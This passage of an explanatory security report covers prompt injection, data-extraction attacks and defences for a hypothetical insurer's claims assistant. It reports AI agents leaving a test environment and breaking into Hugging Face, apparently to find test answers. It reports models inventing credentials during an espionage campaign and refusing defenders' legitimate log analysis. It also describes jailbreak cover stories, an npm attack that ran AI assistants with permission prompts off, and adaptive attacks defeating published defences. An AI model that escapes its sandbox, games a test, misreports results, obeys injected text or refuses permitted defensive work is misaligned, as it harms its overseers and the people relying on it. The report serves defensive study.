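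Microsoft fixed the flaw in May 2025, announced it in June, and knew of no attack on customers. It rated the severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database lists it at 7.5. Reddy and Gujral call it the first known case in which prompt injection caused a concrete leak from a production system, but the idea was older. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes a Copilot flaw from February 2024 in which a phishing email made the assistant gather data from the inbox and hide it in a link that the user still had to click.

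*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) treats EchoLeak as a combination of three abilities, each useful in itself. Copilot could read private data, read text from strangers, and trigger a request that left the company. Without access to private data, there would be nothing to steal. Without strangers' text, an outsider could not give Copilot instructions, and without the outgoing request, the stolen data could not leave the company.

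ShadowLeak, a similar flaw in ChatGPT's Deep Research feature, combined the same three abilities. A crafted email could make the research agent search a user's Gmail account and send what it found to an attacker's web page. Because the agent ran on OpenAI's servers, the victim's company might not have seen the request in its own monitoring. OpenAI fixed the flaw in August 2025, and again there was no public evidence of victims.

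The insurer's assistant has all three abilities. It reads claims files, it reads whatever arrives in the claims inbox, and it sends email. A claimant's message could lead it to attach another person's medical letter to a routine reply. Even if the email tool were blocked, data could still leave in other ways, such as through images in the assistant's answers, bookings with clinics, and any note in the case record that claimants can see online.

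Even if the insurer blocked every route by which data could leave, a claimant could still try to get a larger payout by writing text for the assistant to read. This attack requires an assistant that reads text from strangers and has permission to edit case records, so the insurer should list what the assistant can change as well as what it can reveal.

### How well do the defences hold?

Many defences try to stop the model from following instructions that an attacker has written into the data, and their developers have often reported near-perfect results. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) argues that those results came from weak tests. The developers had mostly tried a fixed list of known attacks, but a real attacker studies the defence and adapts the attack to it.

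The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, took 12 published defences and attacked each with methods that adapt. A typical method works in a loop. One program proposes an attack, the defended system responds, a score records how close the attack came, and the program uses the score to write the next attempt. Some of the 12 defences target jailbreaks, in which users themselves try to make a model break its maker's rules. These are results for defences against prompt injection:

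| Defence | How it works | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks which text the model should trust | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the document | Above 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor | A separate detector flags suspicious text | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | A separate detector flags suspicious text | 71% |
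| MELON | Runs the task again without the user's request, to see whether the document alone causes the same actions | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the method |

Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching had let through as little as 1% of known attacks, and MetaSecAlign 2%. Reddy and Gujral suggest tagging outside content as untrusted, and think strict separation of this kind could have blocked EchoLeak. Spotlighting uses much the same idea, so a tag alone is a weak barrier. Keeping outside emails out of the prompt altogether would give strong protection, but an assistant for claims handlers would then be of little use.

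Detectors failed because many successful attacks looked like routine office procedure, such as a note that company policy requires an extra step before the task is complete. A detector strict enough to block such notes would also block a lot of genuine correspondence. Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors worth having, because they are easy to install and catch careless attackers.

Human attackers did even better than automated ones. In a contest the team ran, more than 500 participants collectively broke every scenario in a subset, while the automated search broke 69% of them.

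Unlike a claimant, these attackers had plenty of computing power, and some of the programs could see a detector's confidence score after each try. A claimant who emails the insurer usually sees only a reply. Nasr and colleagues justify the generous conditions by saying they wanted to know whether a defence works, not how many resources it takes to break, but both matter to an insurer.

### What do the attack rates of 2026 mean?

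A public contest with conditions less favorable to attackers gave much lower figures. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on 464 participants who made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. Participants could write into one email, file or web page that an agent would read. To win, they had to make the agent do something harmful without any sign of it in its final answer. In one scenario, they had to make the agent mark an email about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary.

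Attacks sometimes succeeded against all 13 models, with success rates per attempt ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. More capable models were not reliably safer. Some strategies worked across several model families and in 21 of the 41 scenarios. Dziemian and colleagues regard their rates as an upper limit for a single-turn attack, since participants could read the conversation in advance and knew exactly which action to cause. But the rates average over beginners and experts, so a company targeted by an expert will face a higher rate.

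A rate per attempt says little without the number of attempts. If each attempt succeeded independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts would be:

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

In a different Gray Swan test of Opus 4.5, with very strong attacks, a single attempt worked 4.7% of the time. The formula, which assumes every attempt has the same chance, predicts a 38% chance of at least one success in ten attempts and 99% in a hundred. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, the actual figures were 33.6% and 63%. Repeated attempts helped the attacker a great deal, but less than the formula predicts, probably because almost every attack fails in some scenarios, while an early attempt succeeds in others.

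Newer models are much harder to fool. Gray Swan's benchmark now reports how often an attacker succeeds within 15 attempts. The figures below come from Anthropic's documentation for Opus 5, which Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, quotes, and from The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection*:

| Model | Attacks that succeeded within 15 attempts |
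|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 2.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.9% |

Terra and Luna are considerably easier to attack than Sol, though all three belong to the same model family. An insurer that switches to another model in a family to save money may therefore be giving up security without knowing it.

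The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that OpenAI's next model improved again, resisting 99.79% of indirect injections in an internal test, compared with 96.23% for its predecessor. The failure rate therefore fell from 3.77% to 0.21%. The automated attacker in this test is a version of the one OpenAI uses to train its models to resist injections. This matters because Nasr and colleagues credit only training against an attacker that keeps adapting with real robustness, and only against the sort of attack used in training.

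Opus 5 also had no successful attacks against it as a browser agent in 129 scenarios. VentureBeat reported that attackers hijacked its predecessor, Opus 4.8, in the browser about 31% of the time before additional safeguards were applied. The improvement is real, but zero successful attacks in 129 scenarios is still compatible with a failure rate of about 2% in similar scenarios.

Companies are harder to compare. VentureBeat compared their safety documents from spring 2026 and found that Anthropic showed how attack success grew with repeated attempts, OpenAI gave a single score, and Google published no injection test for Gemini 3. Results also depend on the test. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* criticises Anthropic for playing down evidence that Mythos 5 and its safeguards had become worse at blocking injections, but Mythos 5 beat Opus 4.8 on Gray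 Swan's benchmark.

Schneier thinks nobody can prevent prompt injection in general but that companies are getting much better at blocking it in specific cases, and the figures support this. Better blocking still doesn't make it safe to let a model take serious actions alone. Willison (2026) discusses an assistant that withstood 6,000 attempts, but still advises against any system in which one successful injection could do irreversible damage, because somebody more skilled might make the next attempt. The insurer can correct a wrong summary, but it often can't reverse a payment to a stranger's account or recall a medical letter sent to a stranger's inbox.

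### Designs that assume the model will be fooled

The alternative is to accept that a stranger's text will sometimes steer the model, and to limit what the model can then do. CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues proposed in 2025, does this by separating control from data. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes its three parts. A privileged model sees only the user's request and writes a plan. A quarantined model reads untrusted documents but can't use any tools. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, carries out the plan, tracks where each piece of data came from, and checks a set of rules before every tool call.

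Suppose a handler asks the assistant to find the total in a repair estimate and email it to the insurer's engineer. The work would go like this:

1. The privileged model, which never sees the estimate, writes a plan to open the file, extract the total and send it to the engineer.
2. The quarantined model reads the estimate and returns a figure. If the estimate contains an order to send the whole file elsewhere, this model may well be fooled, but it has no email tool.
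3. The interpreter labels the figure as coming from a claimant.
4. Before the email goes out, the interpreter checks that the recipient came from the handler's request and that the rules allow a claimant's data to go to that person.

The instruction in the estimate can't add a step to the plan, because the plan existed before any model read the estimate. On AgentDojo, a standard set of agent tasks with planted attacks, CaMeL stopped nearly all injections and completed about as many tasks as ordinary designs. Microsoft's FIDES, which PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* mentions, also uses fixed rules, not a model's judgement, to control the flow of information.

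CaMeL doesn't solve the problem of planted facts, because the quarantined model can still return a false total and the interpreter will pass it on. It also suits tasks whose steps are clear in advance, and "Deal with whatever this email asks for" can't be planned until somebody reads the email. Somebody also has to write the rules, and a rule that lets the assistant email any address in a case file would let a claimant choose the address. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) also objects that the plans are written in a form of Python, whose flexibility makes it hard to prove in advance where data will flow.

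A sandbox, which confines a program to approved resources, takes less work to set up but gives coarser control. *Operationalizing CaMeL* notes that if a sandbox permits email at all, an injected instruction can still send sensitive data in a plausible message. The sandbox checks whether the assistant may use email, but it doesn't track whose data is in the text.

The insurer can get much of the benefit without the full design. It can give the assistant access only to the case the handler has open, so that a fooled assistant can't reach other people's letters. It can restrict outgoing email to addresses that staff have verified, and stop the chat window from loading external images. It already requires a handler to approve any change to a payout, but the approval screen should show the old sum, the new sum and the document the new sum came from. The assistant's own explanation isn't enough,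 as Dziemian and colleagues' contest shows, because participants had to make the agent give an innocent account of what it had done.

### Attackers who combine stages

Attacks on training, retrieval and the prompt can support each other, and they can also support attacks that read data. EchoLeak combined attacks on retrieval and the prompt, because the email had to appear in Copilot's search results before its instructions could have any effect.

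Duddu and colleagues explain how poisoning can help someone extract data later. Models tend to memorise rare examples, so an attacker who adds unusual records to the training data can make the model memorise more, which makes membership inference easier. Poisoning can also widen the differences between groups of people in the data, which makes it easier to infer a sensitive attribute or, with a generative model, to extract personal details. Different people can do the poisoning and the extraction. A dishonest worker at the labelling contractor could add the records, and a thief with a handler's password could query the model months later. If the insurer checks for memorisation by planting fake phone numbers, it should repeat the check whenever it adds a new batch of claims, because the earlier result doesn't apply to a model trained on the new batch.

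Read access can also help an attacker who wants to plant text. A poisoned passage works best when the attacker knows how people phrase their questions, and the insurer's prompt logs show this. A thief who copies a week of logs learns which questions handlers ask most often and can plant answers to them in the next repair estimate.

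## How do attackers use AI to find an organisation's data?

Most thieves start with much less than a week of prompt logs, perhaps one stolen password or one hijacked machine. They have to work out where the valuable data is and how to reach it. With AI, it takes less work to explore the organisation's systems and read what is there.

### The attacker's graph

Security teams tend to keep lists of servers, applications and databases, ranked by importance. In April 2015, John Lambert argued in Microsoft's *Defenders think in lists. Attackers think in graphs* that this habit gives attackers the advantage. Each point in such a graph is a machine, an account or a store of data, and an arrow from one point to another means that whoever controls the first can take over the second.

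Lambert's example begins with a shared server that hundreds of employees log in to. An attacker who controls it can collect their credentials. Two of those employees administer two workstations, and administrators of the company's most valuable machine log in to those workstations. The attacker therefore has two routes from the shared server to the target. Because of these routes, the company has to protect the shared server as thoroughly as the target, even though it might rank near the bottom of a list of the company's machines.

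At the insurer, a route to the surgeon's letter might look like this:

1. A handler's stolen password opens a shared drive.
2. An engineer's set-up notes on that drive include a key to the processing workers.
3. A worker holds a credential for the data lake, because it has to fetch documents from there.
4. The lake holds a copy of every claim, without the rules that stop handlers from opening each other's cases.

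No step on this route requires a software flaw. The password's blast radius, everything an attacker can reach with it, includes the medical records of people whose cases the handler has never opened.

Software could search such graphs long before AI agents existed. In 2016, Andy Robbins and two colleagues released BloodHound, a free tool that maps the routes through a corporate network. Robbins says in *How Graphs Changed The Way Hackers Attack* that it finds in seconds what used to take days or weeks to find by hand. But BloodHound needs information about the network first, such as who is logged in where, and it follows the kinds of connection its makers programmed it to follow. It would not identify a line of text in the engineer's set-up notes as a key.

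### What AI makes cheaper

A language model can read those notes, guess what the key opens, try it, read the error message and try something else. People could already do this, but a skilled person's time is expensive, so attackers had to choose which leads to follow. An agent can follow many more, including ones that will probably fail.

Lower costs also change who is worth attacking. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues made this argument in May 2025 in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*. The blogger lucavauda, in *Failure got cheap*, gives their simplified model, which is roughly:

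value of an attack = (profit per victim × number of victims) − cost of finding a flaw and writing the code to exploit it

Suppose 40 small insurers use the same claims software and an attacker could make $2,000 from each. If a specialist charged $150,000 to find and exploit a flaw in the software, the attacker would lose $70,000, so they would leave it alone. If an AI agent could do the same work for $5,000, the attacker would make $75,000. The software's obscurity would no longer protect the insurers, even though the software is no weaker than before.

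AI can also raise the profit per victim, which the formula treats as fixed, because a model can read what the attacker has stolen. A person who spent three minutes on each of the insurer's 200,000 closed claims would need 10,000 hours, or about five years of full-time work. At an illustrative price of one cent per file, a model could read them all for $2,000 and pick out the claimants with the most to hide. Carlini and colleagues tested this on a public archive of emails from Enron, the failed energy company. Without human help, a language model found material suitable for blackmail, including signs that an executive was having an affair with another employee.

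A model that searches by meaning can also find derived copies of data that a search for names misses. If a thief asked a model for anything about people's health, it would probably find the assistant's note about the claimant's lifting limit.

### Three campaigns in 2025

In mid-2025, a criminal used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to steal data and demand money to keep it private. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) calls the operation GTG-2002 and says it affected at least 17 organisations in a month, including government bodies, healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions.

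The criminal gave the agent a file of standing instructions, with a cover story that this was authorised security testing. The agent scanned thousands of the gateways that staff use to connect to company networks from outside. Once inside a network, it collected credentials, identified the important servers and helped to copy out data, including patient records, bank details and export-controlled documents. It also rewrote the criminal's tools when antivirus software blocked them.

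It then analysed the stolen data to decide what to demand, using victims' finances to set the sum. It wrote ransom notes that quoted victims' own figures and threatened them with their industry's regulations. In Anthropic's mock-up of one "profit plan", the options include threatening to publish salaries, selling a list of donors, and demanding money from the biggest donors one by one. At the insurer, an attacker could similarly send a separate demand to each claimant with an embarrassing medical record.

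The evidence for this case has gaps. Anthropic writes that the operation was "potentially affecting" the 17 organisations, so it is unclear how many lost data. It names no victims, does not say whether anyone paid, and illustrates the case with simulated documents. It is also inconsistent about the size of the demands, giving a range that ends at $500,000 in one passage and saying in another that they occasionally exceeded that amount. But Anthropic could see the criminal's sessions with its own product, which is better evidence of how the agent took part than a victim's logs would be.

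Anthropic detected a second campaign in mid-September 2025 and attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it calls GTG-1002. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a few of them. According to a summary by the law firm Paul, Weiss, the group persuaded Claude that it was working for a cybersecurity firm on defensive tests, and Claude then carried out 80–90% of the operation independently. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as the move from exploring a network to breaking in.

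Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes attackers using Claude to search victims' databases and sort the results by their intelligence value. Claude sometimes claimed to have obtained credentials that did not work, or presented public information as an important discovery, so the operators had to check its results. Anthropic considers this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

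Outside researchers soon criticised the account. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, said Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, the technical traces (such as internet addresses and file fingerprints) that other companies could look for in their own logs. Without them, outsiders can't confirm the campaign or the attribution to China. The figure of 80–90% is also hard to interpret. Scanning tools have carried out most of the individual actions in many attacks for decades, so a high share of actions doesn't show that the AI made most of the decisions, though Anthropic does describe it making many tactical ones.

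The third campaign used the victims' own AI tools. On 26 August 2025, attackers published poisoned versions of Nx, a popular set of tools for building software, on npm, the main public index of JavaScript packages. As with the fake torchtriton package, the malicious code ran on the computers of developers who installed it. It looked for command-line AI assistants from Anthropic, Google and Amazon, and prompted any it found to search the computer for files likely to contain passwords, keys or cryptocurrency wallets. To avoid alerting the developer, it started the assistants with permission requests turned off. It then uploaded what it collected to a public page in the victim's GitHub account, where others could copy it too.

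This gave the attackers a free search tool that already had permission to read the developer's files. The benefit was uneven because some assistants refused the request. The malicious code also gathered tokens and keys by ordinary means. The same method could work on the insurer's claims assistant, because anyone with a handler's password can use it to search the files.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

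The fullest public record of an AI-enabled attack comes from Hugging Face, the model-sharing site, which was broken into in July 2026. OpenAI has acknowledged that the attackers were its own AI agents, which had left a test environment. Hugging Face believes the agents were looking for the answers to the test. It first described the attack on 16 July in *Security incident disclosure* (2026), before it knew whose agents they were. Eleven days later it published a detailed reconstruction, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026).

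The agents got in through a malicious dataset. Anyone can upload a dataset to Hugging Face, and the site's processing workers read its configuration to find and load the data. Elastic, a security software company, explains that the agents first tried to make a worker fetch secrets from a remote address, but the software allowed only approved addresses. They then wrote a configuration that pointed to files on the worker itself. The address check did not cover local files, so the worker returned its source code and its settings, which included passwords and tokens. A second malicious configuration hid code in a template, a piece of text with blanks for software to fill in, and the worker ran the code when it filled in the blanks.

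The insurer's processing workers are in much the same position because they have internal credentials while converting files from strangers, in this case claimants' scans.

The agents used the worker to obtain the credentials of the server it was running on. *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a digest by the Italian technology company noze, describes the later steps. At 19:53 UTC on Saturday 11 July, the agents gained full control of a server, and they went on to run their software on eleven servers. At 21:23 they used a stolen key to connect a hijacked server to the company's private network. At 22:43, less than three hours after taking control of the first server, they tried a credential shared by several clusters (groups of servers managed as one). Because of an old configuration error, it gave them administrator rights over all of those clusters.

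They also found a signing key, which the company's systems use to mark access tokens as genuine. With it, they could make their own valid tokens instead of stealing them. Another credential let them write to the company's source code.

Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 actions, which noze breaks down by day:

| Day (July 2026) | Recorded actions | Main activity |
|---|---|---|
| Thursday 9 | 3,779 | Leaving the test environment and setting up a channel for commands |
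| Friday 10 | 1,135 | Quiet exploration |
| Saturday 11 | 7,677 | Taking over servers and spreading through the clusters |
| Sunday 12 | 3,892 | Exploring the internal network and source code with stolen credentials |
| Monday 13 | 1,130 | Copying data out, trying to keep access, and cleaning up |

The two busiest days fell on a weekend. The agents sent commands and stolen files through ordinary public websites, including Hugging Face's own dataset pages, so a filter that blocks addresses with bad reputations would not have blocked the traffic.

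Similar activity two months earlier may have been a warning. The independent researcher Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller traced it back to 13 May, according to *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times. OpenAI's agents had taken over two users' accounts and sent oddly formatted files to Hugging Face's servers. Researchers who reviewed the evidence thought the agents were testing for a way in, but saw no sign that the agents had found one.

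### What data did the agents reach?

The agents could have reached far more than they are known to have read. The only customer content they accessed was five datasets connected with the test, according to the summary reproduced in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026). They also read records of customers' searches on the dataset server. Hugging Face found no changes to customers' models, datasets or applications.

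The agents read the dataset server's internal database but did not alter it, and network traffic records rule out a bulk copy. The agents also had permission to change the source code and opened a proposal to see how the system would react, but reviewers found no unauthorised changes. Hugging Face's published software packages still matched their expected fingerprints.

All of this comes from the victim's own investigation, and noze points out that no independent forensic analysis has confirmed it. SC Media's *Dead drops in public*, a sponsored article by a threat intelligence company, provides some outside evidence. It reports that the company catalogued 544 objects in two public repositories where the agents stored their work, and retrieved 510 of them. They included the agents' tools and stolen files, many largely intact. This confirms part of Hugging Face's account, though it covers less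 than nine hours of the attack. It also means that others could have downloaded the stolen files, whatever the agents intended.

Little customer data was lost, partly because of what the agents were after. Adrien Carreira, who helped write the reconstruction, noticed that the agents set every destructive request they sent to the cloud provider to run only as a simulation. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, quotes him as saying that the agents weren't "trying to break things". An extortionist with the same access would have had good reason to copy the databases and delete the originals.

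### Detection, and models that refused to help

Hugging Face also used AI to detect the attack. A language model separates real signals from the daily noise in its security alerts, and connections between several alerts exposed the intrusion. Several tools had raised alerts while the attack was under way, but the system did not increase their priority, and nobody connected them in time to stop the agents from spreading. Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a person within minutes on any day of the week.

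The security team cut off the agents' network access on 13 July. It closed both routes through the dataset software, rebuilt the affected servers and replaced the credentials it knew the agents had accessed, then began replacing others as a precaution. It also recovered some of the agents' logs from an outside machine they had used as a base.

The team had to work through more than 17,000 events to find out what had happened. It first sent real attack commands and pieces of malicious code to leading commercial models for analysis. The models' safety filters blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Forlini identifies the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which refused a large part of the work.

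The team switched to GLM-5.2, a model with public weights from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on its own servers. With it, the team reconstructed the timeline in hours, which Hugging Face would normally have expected to take days. Running the model in-house also kept the attackers' files, and the live credentials in them, from outside providers. If the insurer sent its logs to a hosted model after a break-in, it would give another company a copy of its passwords and perhaps of the surgeon's letter.

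The model was especially useful for decoding. The agents had split, compressed and scrambled their messages, so a plain search of the logs found only a quarter of the stolen secrets the team eventually identified. The team found the rest once it had worked out how to unscramble the messages. If Hugging Face had relied on the plain search, it could have missed most of the stolen credentials it needed to replace.

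### Old techniques, new persistence

Many security specialists saw nothing new in how the agents moved. Akamai's *Not the Coyote, but the Road Runner* lists seven steps in the attack and argues that none would have surprised anyone in a 2015 security test. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* similarly concludes that the new elements were the attacker's speed and autonomy, and that stolen service credentials caused most of the damage. Hugging Face largely agrees. A capable person could have found the same weaknesses, which included credentials that stayed valid too long and accounts with too much access.

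An opinion piece in SC Media puts more weight on persistence. A human attacker has to decide how much time a target is worth, because every failed attempt takes time, while an agent can try thousands of actions to find out which routes don't work. Hugging Face calls this the most important change for defenders, since the successful route was hidden among thousands of failed attempts.

Over the whole campaign, the agents took one action every 22 seconds on average, day and night, and one every 11 seconds on the Saturday. Many of these actions were only parts of a task. Hugging Face counted 6,280 clusters of related actions, or about one a minute. A team of people working in shifts might have kept up that pace, but few criminals would pay for such a team to attack one company without knowing what it would find.

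Suppose a thief has stolen 400 credentials from the insurer, and three of them open far more than they should. Testing them in random order, the thief will need about 100 attempts on average to find one of the three. A person who carefully tests 20 a day would take five days. An AI agent testing one every 22 seconds would take about 37 minutes. The insurer's weakness and its remedy are the same in both cases, but only the person is slow enough that a weekly review of failed logins might catch them in time.

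Speed also exposes the attacker, because 100 failed attempts in 37 minutes leave a conspicuous trail. Agents are also clumsy in ways that people are not. Elastic lists signs that Hugging Face's investigators noticed, such as repeating an action that had already worked, following a skilled move with a malformed command, and leaving encryption keys behind. Claude's invented credentials in the GTG-1002 campaign are another example. Such mistakes help a defender who is watching, but they don't stop an attacker who can try again.

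It is less certain how soon ordinary criminals could mount an attack like the one on Hugging Face. OpenAI had switched off its usual safety filters for the test, and it attributes most of the activity to a research model it has never released. Criminals have to deceive a commercial model, as both groups in Anthropic's reports did, or run one with public weights, which may be less capable. But an attacker who runs a model privately leaves no record with an AI company, so the known cases come disproportionately from attackers whose provider could see their activity.

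For the insurer, the old techniques are the more useful part of the argument because it already knows how to fix the weaknesses they exploit, but it now has less time to do so. An old set-up error had given the shared credential at Hugging Face excessive rights, and the agents found the credential within days. Lambert pointed out in 2015 that defenders can have full information about their own network, while attackers have to study it piece by piece. Agents can do this much faster, so the insurer needs to trace the routes to its data before an attack.

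## How does a map of the data help defenders?

A data map is a maintained record of where a company stores, copies and derives each kind of data, and who can read or change it. An insurer with a good map can look up which key opens its data lake and what the lake contains, while a thief's AI agent has to find out by trial and error. The insurer can then cut off that access before anyone uses it to steal data.

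### What the map records

Each store of data gets an entry with eight parts. This one is for the insurer's data lake, which pools copies from other systems (its numbers, like all those for the insurer, are illustrative):

| Part | Entry for the data lake | What the insurer can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Location | Cloud storage account, claims folder | Find the copy |
| Owner | Head of analytics | Ask someone why the copy exists |
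| Sensitivity | Medical | Apply the strictest access rules |
| Origin | Nightly copy of the claims database | Trace a false document back to its sender |
| Derived copies | Two training sets and the models trained on them | Pass on a deletion |
| Readers | 35 analysts and engineers, one service account | Remove those who don't need access |
| Writers | The copying job, six engineers | Know whom to ask about an unexplained change |
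| Retention | None set | Choose a deletion date |

The last row is typical of what a map reveals. The insurer never decided to keep claims in the data lake forever, but they stay there because nobody set a date for deleting them.

Derived data needs a sensitivity rating too. In May 2025, the US National Security Agency issued *AI Data Security* with CISA, the FBI and agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the UK. The guidance recommends giving an AI system's output the same classification as its input. By that rule, the assistant's note that a claimant cannot lift more than 5 kg is medical data, even though it names no diagnosis.

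### Building the map and keeping it current

A discovery scan lists the storage accounts, databases and mailboxes on the company's network and cloud services, then searches their contents for patterns such as claim numbers and dates of birth. It can find copies that nobody recorded, such as a spreadsheet of claimants on an engineer's drive. It will miss most derived data, such as embeddings.

Lineage tracking fills some of that gap. Each program that copies or transforms data logs what it read, what it wrote and when. The insurer can then trace the surgeon's letter forward to its embeddings, the fine-tuning set and a particular version of the model, or trace a suspicious answer back to the document it came from. This works only for programs that engineers have set up to keep this log.

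The NSA guidance recommends keeping the history of the data in a signed, append-only ledger, so that nobody can quietly rewrite it. It also advises computing a hash of each dataset, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, and having whoever revises a dataset sign the new version. These measures would expose an engineer who altered closed claims after the insurer collected them, but not a claimant whose repair estimate was false from the start, because a false document still has a valid hash. The ledger should hold reference numbers rather than the documents, or it will become another copy of them that the insurer can't delete.

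For models it buys, the insurer depends on what suppliers disclose. In May 2026, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published a voluntary list of what an AI system's "software bill of materials", an inventory of its components, should contain. The list covers data flows between components and to outside services, whether the supplier logs customers' data or uses it to improve the model, which earlier model the current one came from, and a hash of the model file. According to Morgan Lewis' *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026), it also covers the origin and sensitivity of datasets. The insurer still has to add who or what on its own side reads and writes the data, and when the data is due to be deleted.

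Unapproved AI tools won't appear in any supplier's list. ComplexDiscovery's *Policy without control* (2026) suggests looking for them in network traffic, browser data, login records and expense claims for AI subscriptions. None of these checks would detect a handler who photographs a letter with a personal phone and uploads it to a free chatbot.

### Deleting, narrowing and separating

Deleting data is the surest way to protect it, because nobody can steal a copy that no longer exists. Suppose the claims database deletes old claims on schedule but the lake has kept 48,000 of them. Comparing the map's retention entries for the two stores reveals the problem, and the owner can then say whether anyone still needs the old claims. ComplexDiscovery notes that retention schedules written for document systems often omit the text passages, cached prompts and embeddings in retrieval stores, so the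 insurer should give those their own deletion dates.

The list of readers shows where access is too broad. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which Australia's cyber security agency (ASD's ACSC) wrote with agencies from the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK, gives the example of an agent that handles purchasing. Its owner grants it broad access to finance systems, email and contracts, and reviews its permissions only at the start. An attacker takes over a minor tool that the agent uses, inherits the agent's access, and uses it to change contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because every action is recorded under the trusted agent's name.

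The agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk tasks that involve no sensitive data. The insurer's assistant reads medical letters and edits case records, so its use goes well beyond that advice. If the insurer keeps it anyway, limiting its access is even more important.

Separating systems limits how far an attacker can move. In another of the guidance's examples, an attacker compromises a scheduling tool connected to a customer support agent, then moves to neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds. The insurer can use the map to find similar connections, such as a worker that converts claimants' scans to text and also holds a key to the lake. The insurer could remove the key and send the worker one file at a time to convert. On 30 November 2026, CISA recommended minimal permissions and divided networks in an alert about attackers who use AI agents, according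 to MeriTalk's *CISA Warns of Agentic AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Against Federal Agencies*.

### Checking permissions at retrieval

A basic retrieval store picks the passages closest in meaning to a question, no matter who asks. *AGL-1* (2026), a proposed design for governing AI in companies, adds a check on whether this user or agent may use this document for this purpose. It also logs the query, the identity, the documents and their versions, and the reason for each decision.

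The insurer's indexing software attaches a case number to every passage. When a handler asks a question, the store excludes passages from cases the handler may not open, then ranks the rest. If the store ranked first and then filtered the top five, all five might come from forbidden cases, and the handler would get nothing even if the sixth passage was useful.

Permissions also change. ASD's ACSC warns about systems that check them only at start-up, because an attacker can exploit an outdated approval. The store should check the current permissions for every question, so that a handler who changes teams loses access immediately.

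*Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control* (2025) argues that the check must cover everyone in a conversation. If a handler asks the assistant a question in a group chat that includes a garage owner, the assistant should use only documents that both may read. The paper applies the same principle to fine-tuning, so that people may use a fine-tuned model only if they may read all the data it learned from.

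No handler may open all 200,000 closed claims, so under this rule no handler could use the insurer's assistant. The rule is strict because it treats every training record as something the model might repeat, although experiments have extracted only some. But the insurer can apply it without guessing which records the model might repeat. To comply, the insurer could fine-tune only on material that every handler may read and keep the facts of each case in the retrieval store, where it can check permissions.

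Ordinary software should decide who can access a document, because matching a case number against a list gives the right answer whenever the list is right. In *ARBITER* (2025), language models were 85% accurate at judging whether a person's role permitted access to a document, in a test with invented roles. According to the paper, this isn't yet good enough to deploy.

*Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) points out that even a perfect access check doesn't stop prompt injection, because the user may be entitled to read the document that contains the injected instructions. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) also finds that access and privacy controls commonly make a system slower, less useful or worse at finding the right passage.

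### Planting decoys

The insurer can plant decoys, or honeytokens, in its own systems, much as HD Moore's team hid fake keys in prompts. It might add a fictitious claim that no handler has any reason to open, or leave a fake cloud key in an engineer's notes, and set an alarm to go off if anyone opens the claim or uses the key. *PHANTOM* (2026) points out that a stolen decoy key can reveal a break-in that nobody noticed at the time.

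*Caught in the Act(ivation)* (2026) gives a formula for the chance of catching a thief who picks one key at random from *m* real keys and *k* decoys:

P(detect) = k / (m + k) × (1 − β)

Here β is the chance that the alarm fails. With 40 real keys, 10 decoys and a reliable alarm, a thief who tries one key at random has a 20% chance of triggering the alarm. The chance rises to 69% with five different keys and 92% with ten. Decoys are therefore well suited to catching AI agents that try every key they find.

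The formula holds only if the thief can't tell the keys apart. If a settings file shows which key the copying job used last night, the thief can pick that one and the decoys give no protection. *PHANTOM* adds that decoys made from a template are often recognisable because they have generic user names or don't follow the company's naming habits.

The map helps the insurer choose places for decoys, ideally beside valuable data that few people have reason to open. Lineage records then help engineers keep the fictitious claim out of the training sets. Backup jobs and discovery scans read everything, including decoys, so the alarm has to exclude those jobs and scans. Otherwise, frequent false alarms will soon lead staff to disregard real ones.

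### The blast radius of one credential

To calculate a credential's blast radius, the insurer lists every store that the credential opens, adds any stores opened by keys kept inside those, and repeats until it finds no more. Then it adds up the records in all the listed stores.

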